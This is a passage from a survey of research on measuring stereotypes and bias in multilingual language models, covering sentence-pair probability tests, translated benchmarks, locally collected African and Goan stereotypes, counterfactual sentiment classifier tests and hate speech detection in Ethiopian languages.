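Most of the differences in the hardware row come from model size. An encoder with 125 million parameters takes up about 500 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. An open-weight LLM with 27 billion parameters takes up about 27 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, which is more than most laptops can hold in memory.

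Reading a linear classifier's weights is most useful for finding mistakes in the training data. If the name of a district has a strong weight for "urgent", a speaker of the language can see that immediately and fix it. An LLM can explain its answer in words, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. A commercial provider can also replace or withdraw an LLM, which may change how a system built on it behaves, while a small model on a clinic's own computer stays the same.

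For a new task without any labels, an LLM or the translate-then-classify method is usually the quickest way to start. With several hundred labels, a fine-tuned encoder becomes competitive, especially if the categories follow local rules that an LLM wouldn't apply correctly. With many thousands, a linear classifier may be just as accurate. Results from related languages are a poor guide to which method will work best, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by more than 30 points in Efik and Ibibio on the same sentences. A speaker can label 200 test messages in under two hours. At an accuracy of around 80 percent, a test of that size has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, which is small enough to rule out a method that fails in the language but too large to show which of two working methods is better.

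## Tests for stereotypes inside multilingual models

A test on 200 messages shows how often a model is wrong, but not whether it links particular groups of people with crime, poverty or low-status work. Researchers look for such links by testing the model itself before anyone builds an application on it. They have found stereotypes in most of the models they tested in English. Results in low-resource languages are harder to interpret, because a model that works poorly in the language looks fair in some tests and prejudiced in others.

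### How the tests work

The most common test gives a model two nearly identical sentences, one of which matches a stereotype, and compares their probabilities. In an item from Kumar's *Lost in Translation* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2023 report of that name, the context is "The nurse completed the overnight shift at the hospital." One continuation is "She was exhausted from caring for patients all night", and the other has "he" instead of "she". The model doesn't answer a question. A program reads the probability that the model gives each token of both continuations, averages the logarithms for each, and combines the two averages:

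score = e^s / (e^s + e^a)

Here s is the average for the stereotyped continuation and a is the average for the other. If s is −2.0 and a is −2.2, the score is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.111) = 0.55. A score of 0.5 means no preference, so this model slightly favours the female nurse. StereoSet, a widely used English benchmark, has a cruder score, the share of items on which the stereotyped sentence is more probable. On that measure 50 percent is neutral, and this item counts as fully stereotyped even though the preference is slight.

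Encoders predict hidden words, so researchers hide each token in turn and add up the log probabilities that the model gives the hidden tokens. This causes a problem with rare names, because a tokeniser may split a word like *Tarvotti*, a Goan word for a seafarer, into several pieces that are each easy to guess from the others. In *AmchiBias*, Barbosa, Padó and Weeber (2026) therefore hide the rest of the word along with the token they are scoring.

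Companies rarely reveal these probabilities for their commercial models, so researchers ask those models questions instead. Some questions are direct, such as "Are men inferior to women?", where the expected answer is no. A subtler question is whether one sentence follows from another. In an invented example, "A Luo person bought a goat" does not follow from "A proud person bought a goat". A model that answers that it does has linked the Luo, a Kenyan people, with pride.

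The oldest method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares word vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For example, "physician" might have a similarity of 0.50 to "he" and 0.30 to "she", a difference of +0.20, while "secretary" has 0.25 and 0.45, a difference of −0.20. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 0.40, and a model without this stereotype would give 0. The full test does this for whole lists of words and divides by the standard deviation, so that results from different lists are comparable.

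### English tests in translation

The easiest way to test another language is to translate an English benchmark. *Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) translated 1,042 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs, an American benchmark, with Google Translate and scored six models. The table gives their average score over gender, race, nationality and religion. A score of zero means the model treats both sentences of each pair alike.

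| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | Indonesian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 46.8 | 57.9 | 49.8 | 58.9 | 90.7 |
| XLM-R | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| XGLM | 17.6 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 18.6 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 31.4 | 15.2 | 31.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 11.4 | 26.4 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 10.2 |

Zhou and Lu conclude that models tend to be more biased outside English, particularly in low-resource languages, by which they mean Indonesian and Thai. English has the lowest bias score for five of the six models, but Thai has the highest score for only three, and Indonesian for none.

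The score also has a serious weakness. It measures the size of the difference between two sentences but not its direction, so a model that always preferred the anti-stereotyped sentence would score as high as one that always preferred the stereotype. It also adds up values over all the tokens in a sentence without adjusting for sentence length in each language. Thai text could therefore score high simply because it breaks into many tokens, which may partly explain mBERT's 90.7.

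Kumar tested ten open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters on 362 English items, machine-translated into seven languages, and recorded whether each preference was for or against the stereotype. The average score was 0.536 in English and lower in all 70 combinations of model and language, down to 0.506 in Hindi and 0.505 in Swahili. Rewording the English items typically changed a model's average by only 0.008. The models preferred the stereotyped sentence on 63 percent of the English items and 51 percent of the Swahili ones.

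Kumar also measured how far scores were from neutral in either direction, which helps reconcile the two studies. The average distance was 0.12 in English and 0.11 to 0.16 in the other languages. The models' preferences were about as strong in the other languages as in English, but they matched American stereotypes less often.

In *Automated and Augmented Evaluation of Bias in LLMs*, Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues instead tested models by asking them questions. Their tool, MLA-BiTe, translates and rewords question templates about topics such as sexism, racism, age and politics. They ran it on four models in six languages. The table shows, for four of those languages, the percentage of answers that matched the expected unbiased answer.

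| Model | English | Spanish | Catalan | Luxembourgish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.8 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.7 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 405B | 61.6 | 48.8 | 38.2 | 44.4 |
| Average | 75.6 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 61.1 |

Buscemi and colleagues treat Catalan and Luxembourgish as low-resource and conclude that models appear more biased in such languages. Catalan's lower average comes almost entirely from Llama. Without Llama, the averages are 73.9 percent for Catalan and 74.5 for Spanish. Luxembourgish still averages below English, at 66.6 percent against 80.2.

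That gap may not be bias, though. A model that misread every yes-or-no question and answered at random would pass about half of them, so the test scores poor comprehension as prejudice. The tool also searches the answers for keywords and discards any answers it can't process. It discarded more than 10 percent in six of the 42 combinations of topic and language. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

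### Stereotypes collected in Africa and South Asia

American stereotypes are a poor guide to the stereotypes people hold in Dakar or Goa. *AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,163 stereotypes that 107 volunteers from Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria said they knew. It turned each into a pair of opposing sentences, such as "Igbo people are business-oriented" and "Igbo people are not business-oriented". Nine of eleven open models showed significant bias, preferring the stereotype in 63 to 78 percent of pairs. The pairs were only in English, so the test shows that the models have learned African stereotypes, but not how they behave in African languages.

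Sentence pairs that change the trait instead of the group are also confounded by word frequency. As *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) points out, "All X are lazy" can be more probable than "All X are diligent" for any group because "lazy" is the more common word. AfriStereo pairs "caring" with the much rarer "uncaring", and "intelligent" with the much rarer "unintelligent". Qwen 2.5 preferred the stereotype in every profession pair, which may be partly due to the wording.

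Swapping the group avoids this problem but makes many items unusable. For example, "Working women can't be good mothers" becomes nonsense if only "women" changes. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) applies this stricter design to SHADES, a set of 304 stereotypes in 16 languages. Only 194 were usable in English, 186 in Russian, 166 in Spanish and 158 in Chinese.

*SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) collected stereotypes by telephone from 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, in each person's preferred language. Many interviewers spoke these languages fluently but couldn't write them well, so they took notes in English, except in Swahili interviews. Linguists then translated the English notes back into the original languages. The result was 3,206 stereotypes in 15 languages. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English.

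Verma and colleagues then tested six commercial models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models endorsed a stereotype, with averages over all six.

| Country and language | All six, English | All six, local language | Gemini 3 Pro, English | Gemini 3 Pro, local | GPT-5.1, English | GPT-5.1, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
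| Kenya (Swahili) | 25.2 | 23.3 | 36.2 | 38.8 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| Ghana (Akan) | 11.9 | 21.3 | 21.4 | 34.4 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| Nigeria (Hausa) | 11.7 | 20.0 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 7.8 | 16.8 |
| South Africa (Zulu) | 8.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Verma and colleagues report a higher rate of stereotyping in the local language than in English in 17 of 24 comparisons. In Akan and Hausa, the average was nearly double the English one. However, they write that stereotyping was higher in English in many cases, and suggest that the models often fail to write meaningfully in the local languages.

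One possible reason is that developers train models to avoid stereotypes mainly in English. Another is that models which don't understand the Akan sentences might wrongly say that one follows from the other, whatever group they mention. Comparable rates for traits that nobody associates with the group would separate the two explanations, but the published results don't include them. All three companies have since released newer models.

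Barbosa and colleagues wrote 313 sentence pairs about groups in Goa, India, in English and in Konkani, the local language. One pair contrasts "English speakers frequent upscale restaurants in Panaji" with the same sentence about Konkani speakers. Most of the five encoders they tested strongly preferred the stereotypes in English, but all five scored close to 50 percent in Konkani.

### Imported and local stereotypes

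A model writing in Swahili might repeat an American stereotype or one that Kenyans hold about each other. These problems need different remedies, and few test designs can distinguish them.

| Design | Examples | American or other foreign stereotypes | Local stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English items, translated | Zhou and Lu; Buscemi and colleagues; Kumar | Yes | No |
| Local items, tested in English | Le Beux and colleagues | No | Only as the model expresses them in English |
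| Local items, tested in both languages | Verma and colleagues; Barbosa and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Items from many regions, with a record of where people recognise each | SHADES | Yes | Yes |

For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) had native and fluent speakers write stereotypes and then mark which of the others' stereotypes people recognise in their own region. If a model strongly preferred, in Hindi, a stereotype that Americans recognise and Indians don't, the model must have learned it from text in another language or about another country. The main experiments don't include that comparison. The paper shows the gender results for Chinese and English, and when the researchers asked whether a statement is a stereotype, they used only stereotypes that people recognise in the language of the question. SHADES includes Bengali, Hindi and Marathi, but no language of sub-Saharan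 Africa.

Barbosa and colleagues distinguished groups known all over India, such as Catholics and Kshatriyas, from groups that only Goans talk about, such as the *Mundkars*, a class of tenants. In English, models with more Indian-language training showed more bias about the groups known across India. This suggests that these models had learned general Indian associations but little about Goa.

How Barbosa and colleagues found their stereotypes limits this result. GPT-4o mini suggested 370, and three Goans accepted or rejected each one, so the test could not include a stereotype that the model didn't suggest. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) also used LLMs to generate candidates, which people in 23 regions then checked, and it contains more than 25,000 stereotypes in 20 languages. Asking people for stereotypes first avoids this problem. The Swahili part of Verma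 and colleagues' collection shares only four group names with the Swahili part of *SeeGULL Multilingual* and adds 168.

Asking a model to write freely could reveal associations that nobody thought to list. *StereoTales* (2026) collected stories in ten languages from 23 LLMs and found 1,580 associations between groups and traits. But the 247 people who rated the associations were all from the United Kingdom, so their ratings can't show which ones people in other countries would recognise or find offensive.

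### English inside the model

An LLM processes text in layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's vectors. Normally the model converts only the last layer's vectors into word probabilities. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied this conversion to the middle layers of Meta's Llama 2. When the right answer was a Chinese word, for example, the middle layers gave a higher probability to the English word with the same meaning, and only the last layers switched to Chinese. They concluded that the middle layers represent meaning in a form closer to English than to other languages, though this does not mean that the model translates each word into English.

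The experiments mainly used German, French, Russian and Chinese, which all have plenty of text. The method reads one token at a time, so it is harder to apply to a language whose words break into many tokens. For a small language, the model might rely even more on English-like representations because it has little else to draw on. Or it might fail to connect the language to those representations at all, which would fit the near-chance results in Konkani.

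If a multilingual model processes other languages through an English-like form, English stereotypes could carry over to them. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, call the spread of stereotypes between a model's languages "stereotype leakage". Zhou and Lu found that when they used English Wikipedia text to reduce bias, the improvement carried over to other languages, including Indonesian and Thai, which is one sign that the languages share representations.

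Kumar's results suggest that the transfer of individual stereotypes is weak. If a model reused its English associations, its score on an English item would predict its score on the translation. The correlation between the two scores was 0.23, and only 0.27 for faithful translations, compared with 0.48 between an English item and a reworded English version. Some English preferences seem to carry over, but most of a model's preferences in other languages come from something else, possibly local text or the wording of the translation.

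None of these studies traces a stereotype from an English-like layer to an answer in a low-resource language. Researchers could try this by altering the English-like vectors in the middle layers and checking whether the Swahili output changes.

### Translated items that make no sense

Critics of translated tests point out that an item can lose its meaning in translation. The nurse item above is useless in Swahili, which has the same form for "he" and "she", so both continuations become the same sentence. Kumar had to drop 14 Swahili items, mostly for this reason. Google Translate also translated the name Ebony as the word for the wood. Rewording can break items too. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025), an earlier account of Buscemi and colleagues' tool, describes prompts such as "Is a men better than a women?", which the team prevented by telling the model whether to use the singular or the plural.

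Word-vector tests have the same problem. The Spanish version of WEAT kept the name Amy, which is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper-class. It also compared words for science and art with words for men and women, although *ciencia* (science), *geometría* (geometry), *escultura* (sculpture) and *novela* (novel) are all grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender have similar vectors, so the test partly measured grammar.

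The best way to test whether bad translation explains the lower scores is to check the translations and repeat the test on the good ones. Claude Opus 5.5 judged all 2,497 of Kumar's translations and found that 69 percent fully kept the contrast between the two continuations. On those alone, the average score fell by 0.018 more than rewording could explain, compared with 0.020 on the full set. Bad translation therefore doesn't account for the lower scores, though a native speaker might have found subtler faults.

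A perfect translation of an American stereotype may still describe something that nobody in Kenya believes. A low score then shows only that the model doesn't reproduce an American prejudice in Swahili, and doesn't measure Kenyan ones. Measuring those requires a different test, with items that local people wrote or at least recognise.

### Models that barely know the language

A model that can't interpret a pair of sentences will choose the stereotyped one about 50 percent of the time, as a perfectly fair model would. Qwen 2.5 scored 13.0 in Thai on Zhou and Lu's test, half its score in Chinese. Zhou and Lu attribute the lower score to the model's poor Thai, and the documentation they cite doesn't list Thai as a supported language. In Mitchell and colleagues' yes-or-no tests, five instruction-tuned models consistently gave no meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Marathi.

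Researchers can use a control sentence to check whether a model scores near 50 percent because it doesn't understand the language. StereoSet includes a continuation unrelated to the context, and a model that understands the language should assign it a lower probability than the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations. Barbosa and colleagues used this check and concluded that models scored near 50 percent in Konkani for this reason. The training data of MuRIL, one of the five encoders they tested, contained only 46 Konkani documents.

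Kumar's version of the check averaged 0.68 in English, 0.57 in Swahili and 0.56 in Hindi, so the models understood the Hindi and Swahili items less well. But they weren't guessing at random in Hindi, because scores before and after another model reworded the translated items had a correlation of 0.84. Kumar didn't run the rewording test in Swahili, the only low-resource language of the eight. The models agreed with one another on translated items about as much as on English ones, which is evidence against random answers in Swahili too, although they could all be reacting to the same odd wording.

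### Internal scores and bias in use

Even an accurate internal test measures only associations, while people are mostly affected by what a system does. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether biased associations predict biased behaviour. They trained English and Spanish word vectors, increased or reduced the bias in them, and used them to build systems that detect hate speech and, in English only, systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, the WEAT score had a fairly high correlation with unequal errors in a few conditions, but in most the correlation was absent or negative.

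Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the bias tests' word lists did not match the applications. One WEAT list, for example, covers school subjects, while the pronoun test is about jobs. They repeated the experiment in English with word lists taken from the application's own test data. Internal and applied bias now had a moderate to high correlation for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that results for language models are also sensitive to the choice of data. One internal measure tracked applied bias well when both used the same dataset, but explained only 2.5 percent of the variation when it used a different one.

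Later evidence on the link between internal and applied bias is mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compares five models that sort biographies by profession, and finds that some internal measures track applied bias closely but CrowS-Pairs tracks it less closely. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds a weak link when developers fine-tune a model and a stronger one when they only prompt it. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) supports the finding on prompting. It uses the same measure for the model and the task, and finds that bias in a pretrained model can carry over when people prompt it.

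A test of eight recent LLMs found no reliable link between associating a surname with high status and favouring it in decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) gave the models only a Chilean surname and asked them to spread 100 points over social outcomes, such as the prestige of the person's university. Seven models gave significantly more high-status points to surnames typical of the elite than to common ones. The models then scored identical profiles, under different surnames, for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. For five models, any effect of an elite surname was too small to matter by a threshold that Abdullah X had set in advance. Gemini 3.6 Flash showed the largest difference in association between elite and common surnames, 62 points, but almost no difference in its decisions.

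Across the eight models, the correlation between association and unequal treatment was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could be from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence that no link exists. The profiles also contained clear evidence of merit, so the surname may have had little influence. A model judging a vague or incomplete application might rely on the surname more.

None of these studies of the link between stereotype scores and classifier fairness used a low-resource language, and only Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' Spanish test clearly goes beyond English. A near-neutral score in Hausa or Konkani is therefore no evidence that a classifier built on the model will treat its users fairly, and a high score doesn't prove that it will treat them unfairly.

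## Tests for bias in classifiers built on multilingual models

Stereotype scores poorly predict bias in classifiers, so researchers also test classifiers directly. They usually change only the group mentioned in a sentence and check whether the output changes. In sentiment analysis, classifiers that transfer what they learned from English reviews are often more biased than classifiers built for a single language. In hate speech detection, several LLMs perform no better than chance in Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo, and even in English some current LLMs miss more hate aimed at women than hate aimed at other groups.

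### Changing one word at a time

A counterfactual test compares a classifier's ratings of two sentences that differ only in a detail that should not affect the rating. For example, a sentiment classifier should give the same rating to the Japanese sentences for "The conversation with that person is annoying" and "The conversation with that Korean person is annoying", because the speaker is equally annoyed in both. If the ratings differ, the word "Korean" must be the cause.

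Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez ran bias tests in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, German and English, with about 2,000 to 6,400 pairs of sentences per test. A program made the pairs by filling templates with words for people and emotions. Every language has a gender test, which uses words such as "he" and "she", and Chinese has only this test. The race and immigration tests use group names such as Korean and Okinawan in Japanese, names of immigrant groups in German, immigrants' first names in Spanish and African American first names in English.

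The classifier rates each sentence from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and the bias score is the average difference within the pairs:

bias = average of (rating with the privileged group − rating with the minority group)

The gender test treats men as the privileged group. Suppose a classifier gives the "he" and "she" versions of four sentences ratings of 2 and 1, 4 and 4, 3 and 3, and 5 and 4. The differences are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the score is their average, 0.5, which indicates a bias against women. A negative score would indicate a bias against men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compare their results with a gap of 0.12, about the average that an earlier study found in English systems. A classifier reaches 0.12 if it lowers 12 ratings in every 100 by one step, or if it changes 3 in every 100 from very positive to very negative.

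Because the score is an average, opposite errors can cancel out. A classifier that changes one sentence's rating from 5 to 1 and another's from 1 to 5 scores zero, so the team also counted how often each rating changed to each other rating. A useless classifier that rates every sentence neutral also scores zero, because its rating never changes.

### Separating pretraining from English labels

A classifier built by zero-shot transfer could pick up bias from the multilingual text that its encoder learned from, or from the English reviews that taught it the task. To separate the two, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues added a third system between the monolingual and zero-shot ones:

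| Classifier | Encoder pretrained on | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | The target language | 200,000 in the target language |
| Mixed | Many languages (mBERT) | 200,000 in the target language |
| Zero-shot transfer | Many languages (mBERT) | About 2 million in English |

A difference in bias between the monolingual and mixed classifiers suggests that the encoder is the source, and a difference between the mixed and zero-shot classifiers suggests that the labels are. Bias varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting parameters, even when their accuracy was similar. The team therefore trained each classifier five times and used the majority vote. A developer who trains a classifier only once could by chance get one that is much more or less biased than usual.

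| Test | Zero-shot transfer compared with monolingual | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, gender | More biased, against men | Pretraining |
| English, gender | More biased | Pretraining |
| Chinese, gender | Similar average in the opposite direction, with more extreme errors | English labels |
| German, gender | Less biased | Pretraining |
| Spanish, gender | Less biased | Pretraining |
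| German, immigrants | Much more biased | Pretraining |
| Spanish, immigrants | More biased | English labels |
| Japanese, race | About the same | – |
| English, race | About the same | – |

The paper reports that zero-shot transfer produces as much bias as monolingual transfer or more, and that most of the increase comes from pretraining. Pretraining was the main source of the increase in five of the seven tests where the results changed. In the other two, gender in German and Spanish, the multilingual encoder reduced bias.

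Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted those exceptions. In German and Spanish, articles and adjectives change with the gender of a noun, so an encoder trained on one of these languages learns a lot about gender. The researchers expected an encoder shared among many languages to bring some of this information into English, Chinese and Japanese, which mark gender much less, and to dilute it in German and Spanish. The results matched their predictions in all five languages, though random guessing would also get all five right about once in 32 tries.

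The researchers did not expect racial bias to transfer, because prejudices about race differ between cultures. The bias against immigrants in German may have grown because text in other Western languages contains prejudices about some of the same groups, such as Arabs, while English text contains little about Okinawans. In every race and immigration test, the average bias was near zero or against the minority group, whereas gender bias went in both directions.

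The kind of error also changed. The monolingual Chinese classifier was usually wrong by one step, while the zero-shot one often switched between very positive and very negative. In German, the mixed classifier often gave sentences about immigrants the lowest possible rating. English labels made this less common, but the zero-shot classifier still turned some very positive ratings into very negative ones.

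The design doesn't fully isolate the cause of differences in bias between the systems. Besides covering more languages, mBERT has more parameters than the monolingual encoders (179 million compared with about 110 million) and a larger vocabulary, and it was fine-tuned with a learning rate 100 times higher. The zero-shot classifier also had ten times as many labels as the others, from a different collection of reviews, so the effect of "English labels" includes the effect of more labels.

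These encoders date from around 2019, and all five languages have more text available than Hausa or Quechua. The template sentences about annoying conversations are also unlike both product reviews and most of what people write. The experiment shows that a multilingual encoder can add bias, but not how much a current model would add in a low-resource language. Extending the test to more languages would not take long. Working out the templates with native speakers took the team about a week, and the translation took about four hours per language.

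### Conflicting evidence on the cause

Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, separated pretraining from fine-tuning more carefully. They pretrained their own encoders on Wikipedia, one each for English, Spanish, Chinese, Italian and Hebrew and others for all five together, with the same number of articles per language. They also fine-tuned mBERT on labelled data in one language and in all five. They then filled 63 templates with words for different races, religions, nationalities and genders, and measured bias by how much the predicted probability of positive sentiment varied between groups.

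Fine-tuning on all five languages instead of one increased the spread in 26 of 30 comparisons. For Hebrew sentences about women of different nationalities, it rose from 0.078 to 0.202. Pretraining on all five languages increased the spread in 14 of 30 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Levy and colleagues conclude that multilingual fine-tuning usually amplifies bias and that multilingual pretraining has no consistent effect, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier result.

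The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because they changed different things. Levy and colleagues fine-tuned on labels in the target language plus four other languages, while zero-shot transfer uses only English labels. Their encoders learned five languages, compared with about a hundred for mBERT. Mixed data sources explain part of the fine-tuning effect. The labels came from product reviews in some languages and social media in others, and the change in the predicted probabilities shrank when Levy and colleagues used only Amazon reviews in English, Spanish and Chinese. A developer who adds labels from other languages should therefore check whether they come from the same kind of text.

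Hebrew had the largest spread in 11 of 12 comparisons between languages in the fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R models. It also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary sentences (63 percent with mBERT, compared with 79 percent in English). Levy and colleagues conclude only that all the languages are susceptible to bias. One language can't establish a pattern, but these results are consistent with the concern that people who use a weakly supported language get less accurate and more biased ratings.

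In all five languages, sentences about Black people got less positive ratings than the average for all races. The models also favoured the majority religion and the nationalities associated with each language, such as Israelis in Hebrew. Developers therefore can't assume that a classifier tested for bias in English favours the same groups in another language.

### Are simple classifiers fairer?

A linear classifier has no pretraining, so it can't inherit prejudice from the web, but it could still learn some from its labelled examples. A companion study, *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023; unrelated to Zhou and Lu's later paper of the same name), tested this with the same pairs of sentences. It compared pretrained monolingual encoders with linear classifiers that used word counts, after training both on the same reviews.

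The linear classifiers were the most biased in every language, for both gender and race. They often changed one particular rating to another. The Japanese one frequently moved sentences from neutral to very negative when the person in the sentence was changed to a member of a minority, and the German one from very positive to very negative. The pretrained encoders made many smaller changes in both directions, which partly cancelled out.

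A linear classifier gives a word the same weight whatever the rest of the sentence means. Suppose the word for a Turkish person has a weight of −0.6 because it appeared in a few angry reviews. Every sentence with that word then loses 0.6 from its score, which can be enough to change the rating of a template sentence of only five or six words. The same weight would rarely matter in a 200-word review, so short templates probably exaggerate the bias in longer texts.

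The linear classifiers were also much less accurate:

| Language | Linear classifier, F1 | Monolingual encoder, F1 | Compressed encoder, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.61 | – |
| German | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A simple classifier is therefore not necessarily fairer. But these results come from languages with good monolingual encoders, which most low-resource languages lack. For those languages, the realistic choice is often between a linear classifier and a multilingual encoder, and neither study ranks those two by bias.

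One advantage of a linear classifier is that a developer can delete its weights for group names. Replacing one deleted name with another then doesn't change the output, so the counterfactual score for those words is exactly zero. This helps only with words that someone thinks to look for. In Spanish, for example, adjective endings would still reveal a person's gender.

### Hate speech detection in three Ethiopian languages

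A sentiment classifier should ignore which group a sentence mentions, but a hate speech classifier can't, because hate speech is defined partly by its target. Researchers therefore look at the miss rate, which is the share of hateful posts that the classifier passes as harmless, leaving people exposed to abuse, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless posts that it flags, silencing people who did nothing wrong.

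Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, collected TikTok and YouTube comments on videos by Ethiopian public figures. For each language they tested LLMs on 500 hateful and 500 harmless comments, with English instructions and six labelled examples in the language of the comments. The precision and recall they report imply these error rates:

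| Language of the comments | GPT-4o, missed | GPT-4o, false alarms | Mistral 7B, missed | Mistral 7B, false alarms | Qwen 14B, missed | Qwen 14B, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 11% | 0.4% | 65% | 6% | 13% |
| English mixed with an Ethiopian language | 85% | 8% | 7% | 79% | 60% | 23% |
| Amharic | 79% | 21% | 0% | 97% | 44% | 59% |
| Tigrinya | 68% | 37% | 4% | 96% | 46% | 65% |
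| Afaan Oromo | Over 90% | 7% | 10% | 91% | 76% | 34% |

A classifier that flags comments at random has a miss rate and a false alarm rate that add up to 100 percent, however often it flags. In the three Ethiopian languages, every pair of rates in the table adds up to between 97 and 110 percent. The models were in effect guessing, and they differed mainly in how many comments they flagged. GPT-4o would leave most hateful comments in Afaan Oromo online, while Mistral 7B would remove nearly every comment.

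Mistral 7B has the highest F1 in all three languages, up to 67.3 in Amharic. But flagging every comment as hateful would score 66.7 on this test, because half the comments are hateful. A developer who relied on F1 alone would therefore pick a model that hardly distinguishes hate from ordinary speech.

Some models did worse than random guessing. Qwen 7B classified only 36.5 percent of the 1,000 Tigrinya comments correctly, too few for chance to explain. The way the comments were chosen or labelled may have lowered the models' scores. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

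Fine-tuning on local labels gives much better results. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive but not hateful, or neutral. They fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder pretrained on all 15 languages, and compared it with GPT-4o given 20 examples. The table shows F1 for the hate category alone. Its second column shows the F1 from labelling every tweet as hateful, calculated from the share of hateful tweets in each collection.

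| Language | Every tweet labelled hateful | GPT-4o, 20 examples | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 62 | 67.9 | 78.2 |
| Afaan Oromo | 63 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| Tigrinya | 73 | 64.4 | 85.0 |

GPT-4o was better than the trivial method in Amharic and Afaan Oromo but worse in Tigrinya, while the encoder was clearly better in all three. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.63 in Amharic and Afaan Oromo and 0.46 in Tigrinya, so some of the remaining errors are on tweets that native speakers also dispute.

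False alarms would be a bigger problem in real use than these tests suggest, because both collections contain a far higher share of hate than ordinary social media. If one comment in 100 were hateful and GPT-4o made errors at the same rates as in the English test, then out of 10,000 comments it would catch 86 of the 100 hateful ones and flag about 1,070 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models trained on their data to remove posts automatically, and want a native or near-native speaker to make the decision.

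The gap between English and Tigrinya is itself a bias, because the same model protects Tigrinya speakers less well. Neither study reports error rates by target group, and the data contain too few examples of some groups to estimate them reliably. Of roughly 2,250 hateful tweets in Amharic, 15 target people for their gender, compared with 12 in Afaan Oromo and none in Tigrinya. Political hate accounts for more than a thousand tweets in each language. A classifier could therefore miss every misogynistic post in these languages and its test score would barely change.

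### Missed hate against women

Such a gap exists in English, which has enough test data to look for one. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current LLMs from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a set of sentences that people wrote and checked to test hate speech detectors. They used 421 templates with identical versions for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each hateful template, they compared a model's misses on the version about one group with its average misses on the other six.

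All four models had a balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, above 95 percent. But Hy4, Tencent's model, missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates, or about 9 percent, when they were about women, and an average of only about 1 percent when they were about other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful sentences about women.

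The models' explanations suggest how this happens. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but treated the same sentence about trans people as hate against a group. In 22 of Hy4's 30 misses, the explanation described the sentence as personal or not about a group, while the explanation for the version about another group mentioned that the group was protected. These explanations may not reflect the cause of the misses, but a human moderator would see them.

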